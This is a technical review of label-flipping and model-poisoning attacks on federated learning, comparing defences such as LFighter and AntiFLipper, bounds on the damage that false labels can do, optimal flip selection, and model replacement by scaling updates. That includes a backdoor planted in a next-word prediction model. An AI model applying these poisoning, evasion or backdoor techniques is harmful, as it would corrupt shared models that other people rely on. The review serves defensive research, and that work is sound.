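Tolpegin and colleagues were among the first to use this mark. They pooled the output weights for a suspected source class from every client's update over many rounds and rescaled them. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to plot each update as a point in two dimensions. The malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. This worked even with one malicious client in 50, which the server would have selected about 19 times in the 190 rounds they pooled. A defender who does not know the source class can repeat the procedure for every class.

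These plots show that the mark exists, but they are not a complete defence. Tolpegin and colleagues reported no detection or false-alarm rates, and someone still has to look at the plot and decide which cluster is malicious. All the clients also had a similar mix of classes, which makes honest updates resemble one another.

Jebreel and colleagues automated the process in a defence called LFighter. The server adds up the gradients for each output class across clients and takes the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target. It then divides the clients into two clusters according to their weights for those two classes. It scores each cluster by multiplying its share of the clients by a measure of how widely their directions spread, and discards the one with the lower score. The rule favours removing small, tight clusters because attackers who make the same flip send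 similar updates.

In the reported tests, LFighter kept recognition of the source class close to its unattacked level when up to half the clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, when every client held similar data, it excluded all the attackers. Defences that compared whole updates did much worse on the CIFAR-10 network, though most of them coped with attacks on a small digit-recognition network of 22,000 weights.

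Honest clients can also send similar updates, so similarity alone does not reliably identify attackers. FoolsGold, an earlier defence that reduces the weight of clients with similar updates, failed badly on handwritten digits divided evenly among clients. The honest clients' data was so similar that FoolsGold penalised them and let some attackers through. LFighter has a related weakness because its clustering always produces two groups and it always discards one, even when every client is honest.

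### Accuracy reports, safe rounds and test images

Newer defences use evidence beyond a single round's updates. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), each client tests the current global model on its own labelled data before training. A client with flipped labels will report low accuracy, because the model's correct answers count as mistakes. But an honest client may also report low accuracy if its data come mostly from difficult classes.

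AntiFLipper corrects for this by collecting each client's number of examples and correct answers in each class. Suppose the global model recognises 90 per cent of cars and 50 per cent of cats. A client whose data are 80 per cent cats should report 58 per cent accuracy, and one with 80 per cent cars should report 82 per cent. The server compares each report with the figure expected for that client's mix, so neither client looks suspicious. It also checks whether the client's output-layer update points in a very different direction from the median update. The server gives less weight in the average to clients that repeatedly fail these tests and eventually excludes them, up to a limit of 40 per cent of all clients.

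*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline of honest updates during the first 5 to 15 rounds, which it assumes are free of attackers. In those rounds, the server clusters the output-layer gradients and records how similar the updates in the main cluster are to one another. In later rounds, it rejects any client whose similarity score is too far from this baseline.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) gives the server 1,000 labelled test images. The server applies each update separately to the global model and measures the change in accuracy. Honest updates from unusual data can also lower accuracy, so the server rejects an update only if the result is far worse than the median for that round, or if the update's direction and size differ too much from the others.

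The table compares detection rates. The LFighter figures come from Rahman and colleagues, who ran it alongside AntiFLipper with 20 clients, 40 per cent of them malicious. Shrestha and Joshi used handwritten digits and 50 clients, 20 per cent of them malicious. Their figures count updates instead of clients. "Skew" means that clients hold different mixes of classes.

| Method and data | Skew | Malicious, excluded | Honest, excluded |
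|---|---|---|---|
| LFighter, CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0% |
| LFighter, CIFAR-10 | Moderate | 46% | 8% |
| LFighter, CIFAR-10 | Strong | 21% | 28% |
| AntiFLipper, CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0% |
| AntiFLipper, CIFAR-10 | Moderate | 100% | 0% |
| AntiFLipper, CIFAR-10 | Strong | 96% | 0% |
| Peer-relative screening, digits | Moderate | 96% | 10% |
| Peer-relative screening, digits | Strong | 89% | 23% |

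The comparison is somewhat unfair to LFighter, which looks for one source and one target class, because the attackers swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs. AntiFLipper's perfect record is also partly due to its limit on exclusions. With 8 of 20 clients malicious and a limit of 8, the server cannot exclude an honest client once it has removed every attacker. When 10 to 30 per cent of the clients were malicious, AntiFLipper still found all of them but excluded up to 14 per cent of the honest ones.

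Sameera and colleagues report recall on the attacked class but no detection or false-alarm rates. With a quarter of the clients malicious and five safe rounds, GShield kept this recall at 92.3 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 80.5 to 88.8 per cent for four other defences. On one network-traffic dataset, the figures were 76.8 per cent for GShield and less than 1 per cent for the others. These results depend on the attackers waiting until the baseline is complete, because an attacker who joins in the first round could contaminate it.

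False alarms matter more when attackers are rare. Shrestha and Joshi's screening rejected 23 per cent of honest updates under strong skew. Honest clients outnumbered malicious ones by four to one, so about half of the rejected updates were honest. If only 1 per cent of clients were malicious and the same rates held, about 96 per cent of rejected updates would be honest under strong skew, and about 91 per cent under moderate skew.

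Rejecting updates may not be necessary. Shrestha and Joshi also tested a version that gave suspicious clients less weight without excluding anyone. Under strong skew, it reached 96.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.3 per cent with screening and 79.6 per cent with plain averaging. They argue that explicit rejection is still useful when clients receive payment or credit for accepted work.

### Easy to perform and hard to detect?

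Some researchers disagree that flipped labels are comparatively easy to detect. Jebreel and colleagues describe label flipping as "easy to perform and hard to detect" because it changes the model little and does not affect the other classes. Bal and colleagues call it particularly hard to detect because the inputs stay unchanged. Tolpegin and colleagues warn that a targeted attack can stay "under the radar" in a system with 100 classes or more, where damage to one class barely changes overall accuracy.

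In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested several robust aggregation rules, which try to limit the influence of outlying updates, on handwritten digits. Five of the 20 clients relabelled 5s as 8s. The rules withstood the attack when the clients had similar data but failed when their data differed. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of countering the attack to flipped labels changing an update less than attacks that alter it directly.

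The two views are compatible because they concern different tests. Label flipping is hard to detect from overall accuracy, from the inputs alone, or from the distance between whole updates. It is much easier to detect by comparing labels with those of similar inputs or examining the output weights for the affected classes. In Jebreel and colleagues' results, the flip that turned the whole update by 0.4 degrees turned those output weights by 115 degrees. Li and colleagues also propose a class-by-class check, in which the server tests each client's model on clean examples and favours clients that do well on the classes where the global model is weak.

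### What hides the mark

**Heterogeneous data.** Honest and malicious updates differ most clearly when both kinds of client hold examples of the source class. In an extreme test by Jebreel and colleagues, each client held only one digit, and four of the ten clients with 7s relabelled them as 1s. The attackers' updates ended up close to those of the honest clients with 1s, since both groups were training the model to answer "1". LFighter could still separate them by forming many clusters and, when two clusters favoured the same class, discarding the smaller one. This works only if there are fewer attackers than honest clients who hold the target class.

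Strong skew can also defeat AntiFLipper if the attackers lie about their accuracy. In one test, malicious clients trained on flipped labels but evaluated the global model on their original ones, so their reports looked honest. The check on update direction still caught all of them under moderate skew, but only 1 of 24 over three runs under strong skew. The honest updates already pointed in many directions, and the attackers held so much of some classes that their own reports determined the accuracy the server expected. Falsifying reports goes beyond label flipping in the strict sense, but it takes little extra effort. Ignoring the mix of classes does not solve the problem, since a server that compared raw accuracies under strong skew excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients in a test without attackers.

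A client that flips fewer labels is harder to detect. For a client with 1,000 examples and the confident probabilities used above, 100 flipped labels contribute up to 139 to the total length of p − t, and the other 900 examples contribute at most 22. If the client flips only five labels, they contribute up to 7 and the other 995 examples up to 24, so ordinary variation could hide the flips.

Generic flips that leave less of a trace also do less damage. When malicious clients flipped only a quarter of their labels, LFighter detected 17 per cent of these clients and AntiFLipper detected them all, though it took an average of 39 rounds instead of 15. But plain averaging, which excludes no clients, gave the most accurate model (73.6 per cent, compared with 72.1 for AntiFLipper). Removing the attackers also removed the three quarters of their data that still had correct labels.

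A few flips can still do serious harm when the relabelled examples share a feature, such as green cars relabelled as birds. If every green car has the false label, and the comparison between images gives enough weight to colour, a green car's nearest neighbours will be other green cars with the same false label, so comparing their labels will not reveal the error. Dey and Islam found in an experiment that the result also depends on whether the features come from the poisoned model or from an independent one.

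A server that tests updates on its own images may not have any that reveal the attack. Green cars make up 0.06 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, so a random test set of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. The output weights for cars and birds should still show some trace of the attack, particularly if the attacker trains on little besides the flipped images. However, all the detection rates above come from attacks that relabelled whole classes or random examples, so they are weak evidence about patterned flips.

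Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the server, which also hides evidence of label flipping. LFighter, GShield and peer-relative screening all have to examine each client's update separately. If the server receives only the sum of ten updates, one attacker's changes are mixed with those of nine honest clients, and the server cannot trace even an obvious anomaly to the client that caused it. A server with trusted examples can still test the combined model class by class, but this reveals damage without identifying the attacker. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe such conflicts between privacy and security as a general problem in federated learning.

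Rahman and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a partial solution for the accuracy reports. The clients could add up their class counts under secure aggregation, and each could then calculate the difference between its own accuracy and the expected accuracy and send only that number. This would still rely on attackers to report the number truthfully, and the check on update direction would still need the individual output-layer updates.

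### Easy compared with what?

Label flipping is easiest to detect when there are many false labels, the honest clients have similar data, and the server can inspect each update. It is also easier to detect than attacks that give the attacker more control, because an attacker who can change only labels has to run the same training program as everyone else and send the resulting update. The attacker can flip fewer labels to weaken the trace that flipped labels leave in the output layer, but cannot remove that trace and keep the rest of the attack.

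Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could evade their direction check by also aligning its output-layer update with the median of the other clients' updates. The client would then be manipulating the model directly as well as flipping labels.

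## What can direct changes to the model do that flipped labels cannot?

A client that edits its update can send the server any list of numbers of the right length, while one that only flips labels has to send whatever the training program computes from its real inputs and false labels. Flipping labels therefore limits the magnitude and direction of the update.

Suppose a server averages the updates of ten clients, nine of them honest. If the honest updates add up to S, an attacker who wants the average to be v can send 10v − S. A single client that can guess S can therefore set the average to any value, which is the idea behind model replacement. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) cites a 2017 proof that one malicious client can do this when the server averages gradients. False labels would achieve the same only if some labelling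 of the client's data happened to produce 10v − S.

### The updates that false labels can produce

The limits of label flipping are easiest to see in softmax regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the input's features. The gradient from one example is (p − t)x, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, t is the label vector and x is the input. Since p − t is never longer than √2, the gradient is never longer than √2 times the length of x. A client averages the gradients of its examples, so one training step can't move its model further than the learning rate times √2 times the average length of its inputs. Several local steps can move it further, but the protocol fixes how many a client takes.

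Flipping labels also limits the direction of a client's update. For each class, the client's gradient is a weighted sum of its inputs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. If every image in a set of handwritten digits has a black corner, the corner pixel is always zero, so no choice of labels can change the model's weights for that pixel. A client that edits its update can change those weights directly, for example to make the model misread any digit with a white dot in that corner.

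*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends a diagram by Bouaziz and colleagues that ranks attackers by the gradients they can produce. Each row of the diagram allows fewer gradients than the row above.

| What the attacker can change | Gradients within reach |
|---|---|
| The update itself | Any vector |
| Labels and inputs, without restriction | Those that some list of numbers with some label produces |
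| Labels and inputs, with valid pixel values | Those that some possible image produces |
| Labels of existing inputs | At most one for each way of labelling them |

The last set is finite but can be enormous. With 600 examples and ten classes, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ ways to assign the labels, but all the resulting gradients stay within the same length limit. In softmax regression, an attacker who can change the inputs can exceed that limit by making x as long as they like.

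### What a limited disturbance costs

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how far such limited gradients can throw off training. They assume that poisoned clients have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol. Write ḡ for the average gradient of the honest clients. Three quantities then determine the result:

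- δ is the share of clients that are poisoned.
- A, the disturbance, is the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and ḡ.
- ξ, the heterogeneity, is the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and ḡ.

If h is the average gradient of the poisoned clients, a server that takes the plain mean gets (1 − δ)ḡ + δh. This differs from ḡ by δ(h − ḡ), whose length is at most δA. Training goes wrong once ḡ is short enough for this error to cancel it. Peng and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the squared length of ḡ averages at most a constant times δ²A². On unattacked data, training would bring it close to zero.

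For a robust aggregation rule, the corresponding bound is a constant times ρ²ξ². The rule's output differs from the average of the honest messages by at most ρ times the distance between that average and the honest message farthest from it. The bound does not depend on the disturbance A, so it holds whatever the malicious clients send. But it grows with the differences between honest clients, because the rule may treat an honest client with unusual data as an attacker.

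No rule can avoid this confusion completely. Suppose nine clients send the same message and a tenth sends a different one. The tenth may be poisoned, or it may be honest with unusual data while one of the nine is poisoned. The server receives the same ten messages either way and so trains the same model, but the honest clients' average gradient differs between the two cases, so the model must be wrong in at least one of them. Peng and colleagues use this argument to show that, for any rule that has no advance information about which clients are honest, the error is at least a constant times δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ².

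If A is of the same order as ξ, each of these bounds is ξ² times a factor, which the table gives without constants. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each weight before averaging. Centred clipping shortens messages too far from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average.

| Rule | Factor | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
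| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Lower bound for any rule | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The plain mean matches the lower bound, up to a constant, at every share δ of poisoned clients. The other rules do not. The bound for trimmed mean grows without limit as δ approaches a half, and the bound for FABA does so as δ approaches a third.

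The missing constants are large. With nine honest clients, the constant in the full bound for trimmed mean is 81 times the one for the mean. Including the constants makes trimmed mean look even worse, but the actual error can be far below an upper bound, so the table does not prove that trimmed mean performs this badly.

The comparison also depends on A being of the same order as ξ. When the clients hold similar data, their honest gradients nearly coincide and ξ is close to zero, but false labels still produce a sizeable A, so robust rules have the better bound. At the other extreme, where each client holds a single class that no other client has, Peng and colleagues prove that A and ξ are of the same order in softmax regression if the clients' inputs are of similar size. With nine honest clients and ten classes, their inequalities still allow A to be about eight times ξ, which makes A² more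 than 60 times ξ². In their experiments, A and ξ were close both for softmax regression and for small neural networks, although nothing has been proved about A for the networks.

### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of which relabelled every digit b as 9 − b or as the class to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When they divided the digits evenly among the clients and trained a softmax regression, the plain mean was clearly less accurate than all four robust rules, as the theory predicts. When each client held a single digit, every rule was less accurate than an unattacked model, but the plain mean came closest. Some loss was unavoidable in that case because only the poisoned client had images of its digit. Even if the server had excluded that client, the model would have misclassified the test images of that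 digit, about a tenth of the total. The mean generally remained the best rule when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned.

They also trained a small neural network on the digits while varying the heterogeneity of the data and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. A smaller value of the parameter β spreads the classes less evenly, which makes the data more heterogeneous. The table shows some of the results as percentages of test images classified correctly. LFighter is the defence by Jebreel and colleagues that clusters clients by their output-layer gradients.

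| β | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |

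The paper's title overstates these results. The mean was the most accurate in 15 of the 30 settings that included false labels. It did best when the data were very heterogeneous or when the client flipped only some of its labels. When the client flipped all its labels at β = 0.1, LFighter beat the mean by 11 points.

Much of the mean's advantage comes from its higher accuracy before the attack, as the last row shows. With no false labels, the robust rules were 3 to 14 points less accurate than the mean because they discarded or shortened honest updates. Flipping every label at β = 0.01 lowered the mean's accuracy by about 9.5 points and that of the other rules by 5 to 9.5, so the mean withstood the attack no better than they did.

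The theorems also concern the loss averaged over all honest clients, so they do not rule out heavy damage to one class. For example, Tolpegin and colleagues' model stopped recognising dogs while its overall accuracy fell by only four points.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the theory to networks without a server, in which each client averages its model with those of its neighbours. Poisoned clients that make up a tenth of the whole network can be a third of one client's neighbourhood, which is a problem for robust rules because they work locally. The error of a suitably weighted mean depends only on the share of poisoned clients in the whole network. In a test with ten clients holding one digit each, the mean did well in both networks tried, but five robust rules did worse than it in one of them.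 The researchers note that a limited A is a reasonable assumption for false labels, but not for attackers who can send arbitrary models or train on arbitrary data.

### Choosing new flips in every round

The limits on false labels do not determine how much harm an attacker can do within them. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi consider an attacker who knows the current model and everyone's gradients, and who chooses again in every round which labels to flip. The attacker controls a share k of the examples and may flip the labels of up to a share b of those, so at most a share kb of all labels is false.

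The attacker would like to maximise the final model's error, but that depends on all later rounds. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi substitute a goal for a single round, which is to choose the labels that minimise

⟨Δ, g⟩,

where g is the average gradient that the server will compute and the brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. For an untargeted attack, Δ is the gradient that honest labels would have given. Minimising the product therefore turns the training step away from the honest one, and if it becomes negative, the step raises the honest loss. An attacker who wants to reach a particular model instead sets Δ to the difference between that model and the current one.

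In softmax regression, Δ has one row for each class, Δ_c. Relabelling an example x from its true class y to class c lowers the objective by

(⟨Δ_c, x⟩ − ⟨Δ_y, x⟩)/N,

where N is the number of examples in the batch. The best flips then follow from a simple procedure.

1. For each example under the attacker's control, find the class c with the largest ⟨Δ_c, x⟩.
2. Calculate how much relabelling the example as c would lower the objective.
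3. Flip the examples with the largest reductions until the budget runs out, and stop early if no remaining flip would help.

An honest training step lowers the score of class c on input x in proportion to ⟨Δ_c, x⟩. In the untargeted attack, an attacker following the rule therefore picks the examples on which an honest step would make the most progress, and gives each one the label whose score that step would lower most.

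Taking the largest reductions gives the best total because the objective is a constant plus a separate term for each example, and only the budget links the examples. The attacker looks only one step ahead and ignores how the model will respond over the rest of training, which avoids the interactions between flips that made the attacks on support vector machines so hard to compute. The result is therefore optimal for each round, but not necessarily for the final accuracy.

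El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi varied k and b separately on a task of telling handwritten 0s from 1s. For the same number of flips, access to more examples usually helped the attacker more than permission to flip a larger share of them. Suppose the attacker can flip 50 labels in a batch of 1,000 examples. If it controls only 50 examples, it has to flip them all, but if it controls 500, it can flip the 50 that help it most. If the possible reductions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reduction per flip would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

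They tested the attack on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with examples divided evenly among the clients and results averaged over six runs. Chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and accuracy dropped visibly with 5 per cent of labels flipped. The rule also worked on a two-layer neural network, which the proof doesn't cover.

They then compared the chosen flips with Little is Enough, an attack that changes the update directly. Each malicious client sends the average honest update with every weight shifted by a few standard deviations, a change small enough to resemble ordinary variation. The chosen flips did almost as much damage as this attack against trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight.

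This is the best evidence that false labels can rival direct changes to the model, but the comparison favours label flipping in several ways. The direct attack used a fixed shift of three standard deviations, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues adjust the shift to do the most harm to the rule in use. Trimmed mean removed only the top and bottom 10 per cent of values, although the attackers corrupted up to 45 per cent of the data. The comparison also matched the share of flipped labels to the share of malicious clients, which ignores any examples the label flipper controls but leaves unchanged.

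The attacker is also assumed to know more than is realistic, since a client in federated learning does not normally see the other clients' gradients. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker could train a substitute model on its own examples and use it to choose which labels to flip, but they expect this to be less effective and did not test it.

Their attack was hard to detect from the length of updates, because the malicious clients' gradients were on average only 0.04 to 2.8 per cent longer than the honest ones. False labels produce large gradients in a confident model, but this model probably stayed unsure because the researchers rescaled every image to length 1 and used a low learning rate, so true labels would have produced long gradients too. The researchers did not check whether the output weights for particular classes revealed the attack.

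### Poisoned data in place of a direct change

An attacker who can also add examples or alter inputs can sometimes fully match an attack on the update. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves this for one kind of federated learning. ("Byzantine" is the field's term for participants who may send anything.) There, each user keeps a personal model, and a penalty draws the personal models and a shared global model towards each other. In each round, a user reports the pull of its personal model on the global one.

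Under the theorem's conditions, a user who can bring the global model to a target by sending false gradients can also bring it as close to that target as they like by supplying false data. The proof converts the gradient attack into a data attack. The theorem requires the users' losses to be convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the learning rate to be constant. A user who supplies enough honest data must eventually recover the model that labelled those data, and the false gradients must converge to a fixed value.

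1. Take the fixed gradient g that the direct attack eventually sends to hold the global model at the target.
2. Find a personal model that would exert the same pull. If the penalty is λ times the squared distance between the models, this is the target minus g/(2λ).
3. Label a large number of random inputs with that model. Ordinary training on these data recovers the model, which then exerts the required pull without any tampering.

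This is compatible with the limit on A because the settings differ. Peng and colleagues give every client the same number of examples and average the losses over them. Farhadkhani and colleagues add up the losses, so a user with more examples has more influence, and they set no limit on the number of examples. Under a squared penalty, a personal model's pull also grows with distance, so an extreme one can outweigh many users.

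The test had ten honest users, each holding 6,000 handwritten digits, and one attacker who wanted the global model to classify 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on, with 9 as 0. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 invented examples, 3.3 per cent as many as the honest users had. The attacker chose examples to which a model assigns all the labels about equal probability, which made them especially informative, and some had pixel values outside the valid range. A version with valid values also worked but needed many more examples. In linear regression, one invented example is enough in theory, though it has to be so extreme that a simple outlier check might find it.

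The direct version of this attack failed to take over the global model when Farhadkhani and colleagues changed the penalty from the squared distance between models to the distance itself. This change put a fixed limit on how strongly any user could pull the global model.

The theorem applies to training the last layer of a deep network with the other layers frozen, provided the attacker can find inputs that produce the internal signals the attack requires. It does not cover deep networks as a whole. Swapping two neurons changes a network's weights but not its outputs, so even unlimited honest data cannot identify one correct set of weights.

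Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether poisoned data can imitate attacks on the gradient in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, their attacker computed a harmful gradient from the current weights, then adjusted the pixels of its images to produce a gradient as close to the harmful one as possible. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the network has weights, so an exact match is usually impossible.

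When the attacker sent gradients directly and the server averaged all the gradients it received, 1 per cent harmful gradients was enough to reduce accuracy to about 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, in every setting tested. Poisoned images were less reliable. With plain gradient steps and 1 per cent poisoned images, images that imitated the Little is Enough attack made training collapse in three of four runs, but images that imitated two other attacks at most slowed it slightly. With Adam, a training method that rescales each step, poisoned images never made the network useless. At 20 per cent, they lowered its best accuracy from 67.1 per cent to between 61.2 and 62.5 per cent, and delayed that best result from the fourth pass through the data to between the 17th and the 34th. The attack weakened as the researchers required the poisoned images to look more like real ones.

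These experiments show that data poisoning comes closer to matching direct changes than many researchers had assumed, at least when the attacker sees the current weights and can create new images every round. A theoretical result suggests that some difference remains. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that, for some data, an attacker who sends arbitrary updates can increase the generalisation error, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, by more than any data poisoning can. This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, which is about the models an attacker can steer training towards.

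### Multiplying the update

A client that has trained on flipped labels can go beyond the length limit by multiplying the result by a scaling factor γ before sending it. If its gradient is h, the server receives γh, which differs from the honest average by

γh − ḡ = γ(h − ḡ) + (γ − 1)ḡ.

Late in training ḡ is short, so the last term has little effect and the disturbance grows from A to roughly γA. The bound for the plain mean grows from δ²A² to about γ²δ²A². The bound for trimmed mean stays the same because it doesn't depend on what the malicious clients send. The table gives the earlier factors for several values of γ, again without constants and with A equal to ξ before scaling.

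| γ | Mean, δ = 0.1 | Trimmed mean, δ = 0.1 | Mean, δ = 0.3 | Trimmed mean, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.016 | 9 | 0.56 |

The mean loses its advantage once γ exceeds 1.25 when a tenth of the clients are poisoned, or 2.5 when three tenths are. Including the full constants would raise these thresholds, to about 11 with nine honest clients and one poisoned client, but would not change the growth with γ².

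Scaling changes the size of the update but not its direction, which still depends on the inputs and their false labels. The attacker would have to edit the update itself to change the weights of a pixel that is always black. But scaling is enough to overcome the dilution that protects a plain mean. With ten clients and γ = 9, the one poisoned update counts as much in the average as the nine honest ones combined.

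## How much stronger do flipped labels become when the attacker also alters the model update?

A client that trains on flipped labels and then multiplies its update can do far more damage than one that only flips labels. In experiments published in 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that one such client in 100 was as successful as 20 clients that sent unscaled updates. An attacker can also give the flipped examples more weight in local training, or send the same poisoned update from several fake clients. These methods require less control over the update than scaling does, but they strengthen the attack less.

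### More weight on the flipped examples

An attacker who controls a client's training program can make each flipped example count several times in the gradient. Adding copies of the example to the training data has the same effect, so an attacker who can add examples does not have to change the program.

Giving flipped examples more weight strengthens the attack only up to a limit. If a tenth of a client's examples have flipped labels and the client gives each of them five times the normal weight, their share of the total weight rises from 10 per cent to 36 per cent (5/14). That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the client still supplies only one update among many. Its gradient also remains an average over examples, so the limit on the gradient's length still applies.

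*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) tested this on image generators, which produce a picture to match a given label. Malicious clients relabelled all their images of one class as another, for example 3s as 2s, so that the generator would draw a 3 when asked for a 2. They gave the flipped images either the normal weight or five times that weight. The table shows a statistical distance between images of the source class and the images generated for the target label. A lower distance means the two look more alike, so the attack did more damage. Each cell gives the result for normal weight, then for fivefold weight.

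| Malicious clients, of 50 | Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 221 | 118 | 305 |
| 10 | 223, 190 | 118, 103 | 309, 269 |
| 20 | 160, 183 | 91, 92 | 224, 258 |
| 30 | 164, 151 | 92, 81 | 229, 219 |
| 50 | 142, 109 | 79, 60 | 198, 169 |

The extra weight usually helped the attacker, but with 20 malicious clients the normal weight did more damage on all three data sets, though sometimes only slightly. Shah and Ghosh's theory does not predict this. In it, damage depends on the number of attackers multiplied by the weight, so ten attackers using fivefold weight should do as much damage as 50 using normal weight. On the handwritten characters, the distances were 190 and 142. Shah and Ghosh describe such pairs of results as similar, but their own figures contradict this. The ceiling may partly explain the difference,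 since a higher weight inside one client does not increase that client's share of the average.

A malicious client can increase that share by overstating its number of training examples, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey of backdoor attacks. Many servers weight each client by this number. If ten clients hold 600 examples each and one of them claims 5,400, its weight in the average rises from 10 to 50 per cent. A server can prevent this by weighting all clients equally, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' averaging rule does.

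### Copies from fake clients

An attacker who can register extra clients can send a poisoned update several times. *SCA* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues) simulated such an attack with 50 real clients, from which the server picked five in each round. The malicious clients relabelled one class as another, averaged their local models, and all sent the average. Each also created five to nine fake clients that did the same.

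The table shows what share of the merged updates came from the attacker. The last column gives the expected share if the server picked at random from all clients, real and fake.

| Malicious share of real clients | No fake clients | Five fake clients each | Expected with five each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 22% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 21% | 41% | 60% |
| 40% | 39% | 66% | 80% |

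Most of the measured shares are well below the expected ones, which suggests that the server did not choose evenly among all the identities. The damage is consistent with the measured shares. When the attackers relabelled airplanes as birds in CIFAR-10, making 20 per cent of clients malicious, with five fake identities each, lowered overall accuracy about as much as making 40 per cent malicious with no fake identities. In both cases, the attackers supplied about 40 per cent of the merged updates.

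Fake clients therefore increase the number of malicious updates without making any single update more powerful. If an attacker supplies 41 per cent of the updates, the other 59 per cent still counteract them. The fake clients also send identical updates, which defences such as FoolsGold penalise. Xiao and colleagues argue that averaging the malicious models makes them harder to detect. In plots of the gradients, they counted fewer abnormal ones than in an ordinary label-flipping attack that supplied a similar share of updates, but they did not test their attack against a defence designed to catch copies.

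### Replacing the global model

Scaling removes the ceiling. Suppose an attacker has trained a local model X on flipped labels. An honest program would send the difference X − G, where G is the current global model. The attacker sends γ(X − G) instead. If H is the sum of the honest updates in that round, the averaging formula gives

new G = G + (ηγ/n)(X − G) + (η/n)H,

where n is the total number of clients and η is the server's learning rate. The attacker's update moves the global model a fraction ηγ/n of the way to X. With γ = n/η this fraction is 1, and the formula reduces to

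new G = X + (η/n)H.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. It assumes that the honest updates nearly cancel, so that H is close to zero and the new global model is almost exactly X. The assumption is reasonable late in training, when the model already fits what the clients' data have in common and each honest update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. Early in training, the honest updates mostly point in the same direction, so H is large and can overwrite part of what the attacker has added.

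The table shows how far one update moves the global model towards X. There are 100 clients and the server picks ten per round, so η = 10 gives a plain average.

| Scaling factor γ | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 25 | 25% | 250% |
| 100 | 100% | 1,000% |

An attacker who moves the global model only part of the way in one round can still succeed if the server picks them again. With η = 1, if the honest updates cancelled out and the server picked the attacker five times, the global model would move 76 per cent of the way to the attacker's model with γ = 25, but only 5 per cent without scaling.

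In Perifanis and Pavlidis' sketch experiment, unscaled false labels had an effect only when they covered most of the attacked class across all clients. An attacker who replaces the global model does not need that majority, because every client receives the model trained on the attacker's data. That data must still include enough correctly labelled examples of the other classes, or the replacement will ruin overall accuracy and reveal the attack.

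### What one scaled update achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on the CIFAR-10 cars and on a model that predicts the next word of a sentence. In the image task, the attacker had 640 ordinary images as well as the relabelled cars. It made six training passes through its data instead of two, used a lower learning rate, and multiplied its update by 100.

In the word-prediction task, each of 83,293 Reddit users was a client, and the server picked 100 per round. The attacker chose an opening such as "pasta from Astoria is" and wanted the model to continue with "delicious". The next word serves as the label in this task, but the attacker did more than change labels, because it inserted whole sentences into its training text. The attacker also computed the loss only on the last word. With η = 800, the scaling factor needed to replace the global model was again about 100.

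In both tasks, they compared the attack with one that poisoned the data in the same way but sent its updates unscaled.

| Test | Scaled updates | Unscaled updates |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker in one round | Almost 100% success at once | No backdoor |
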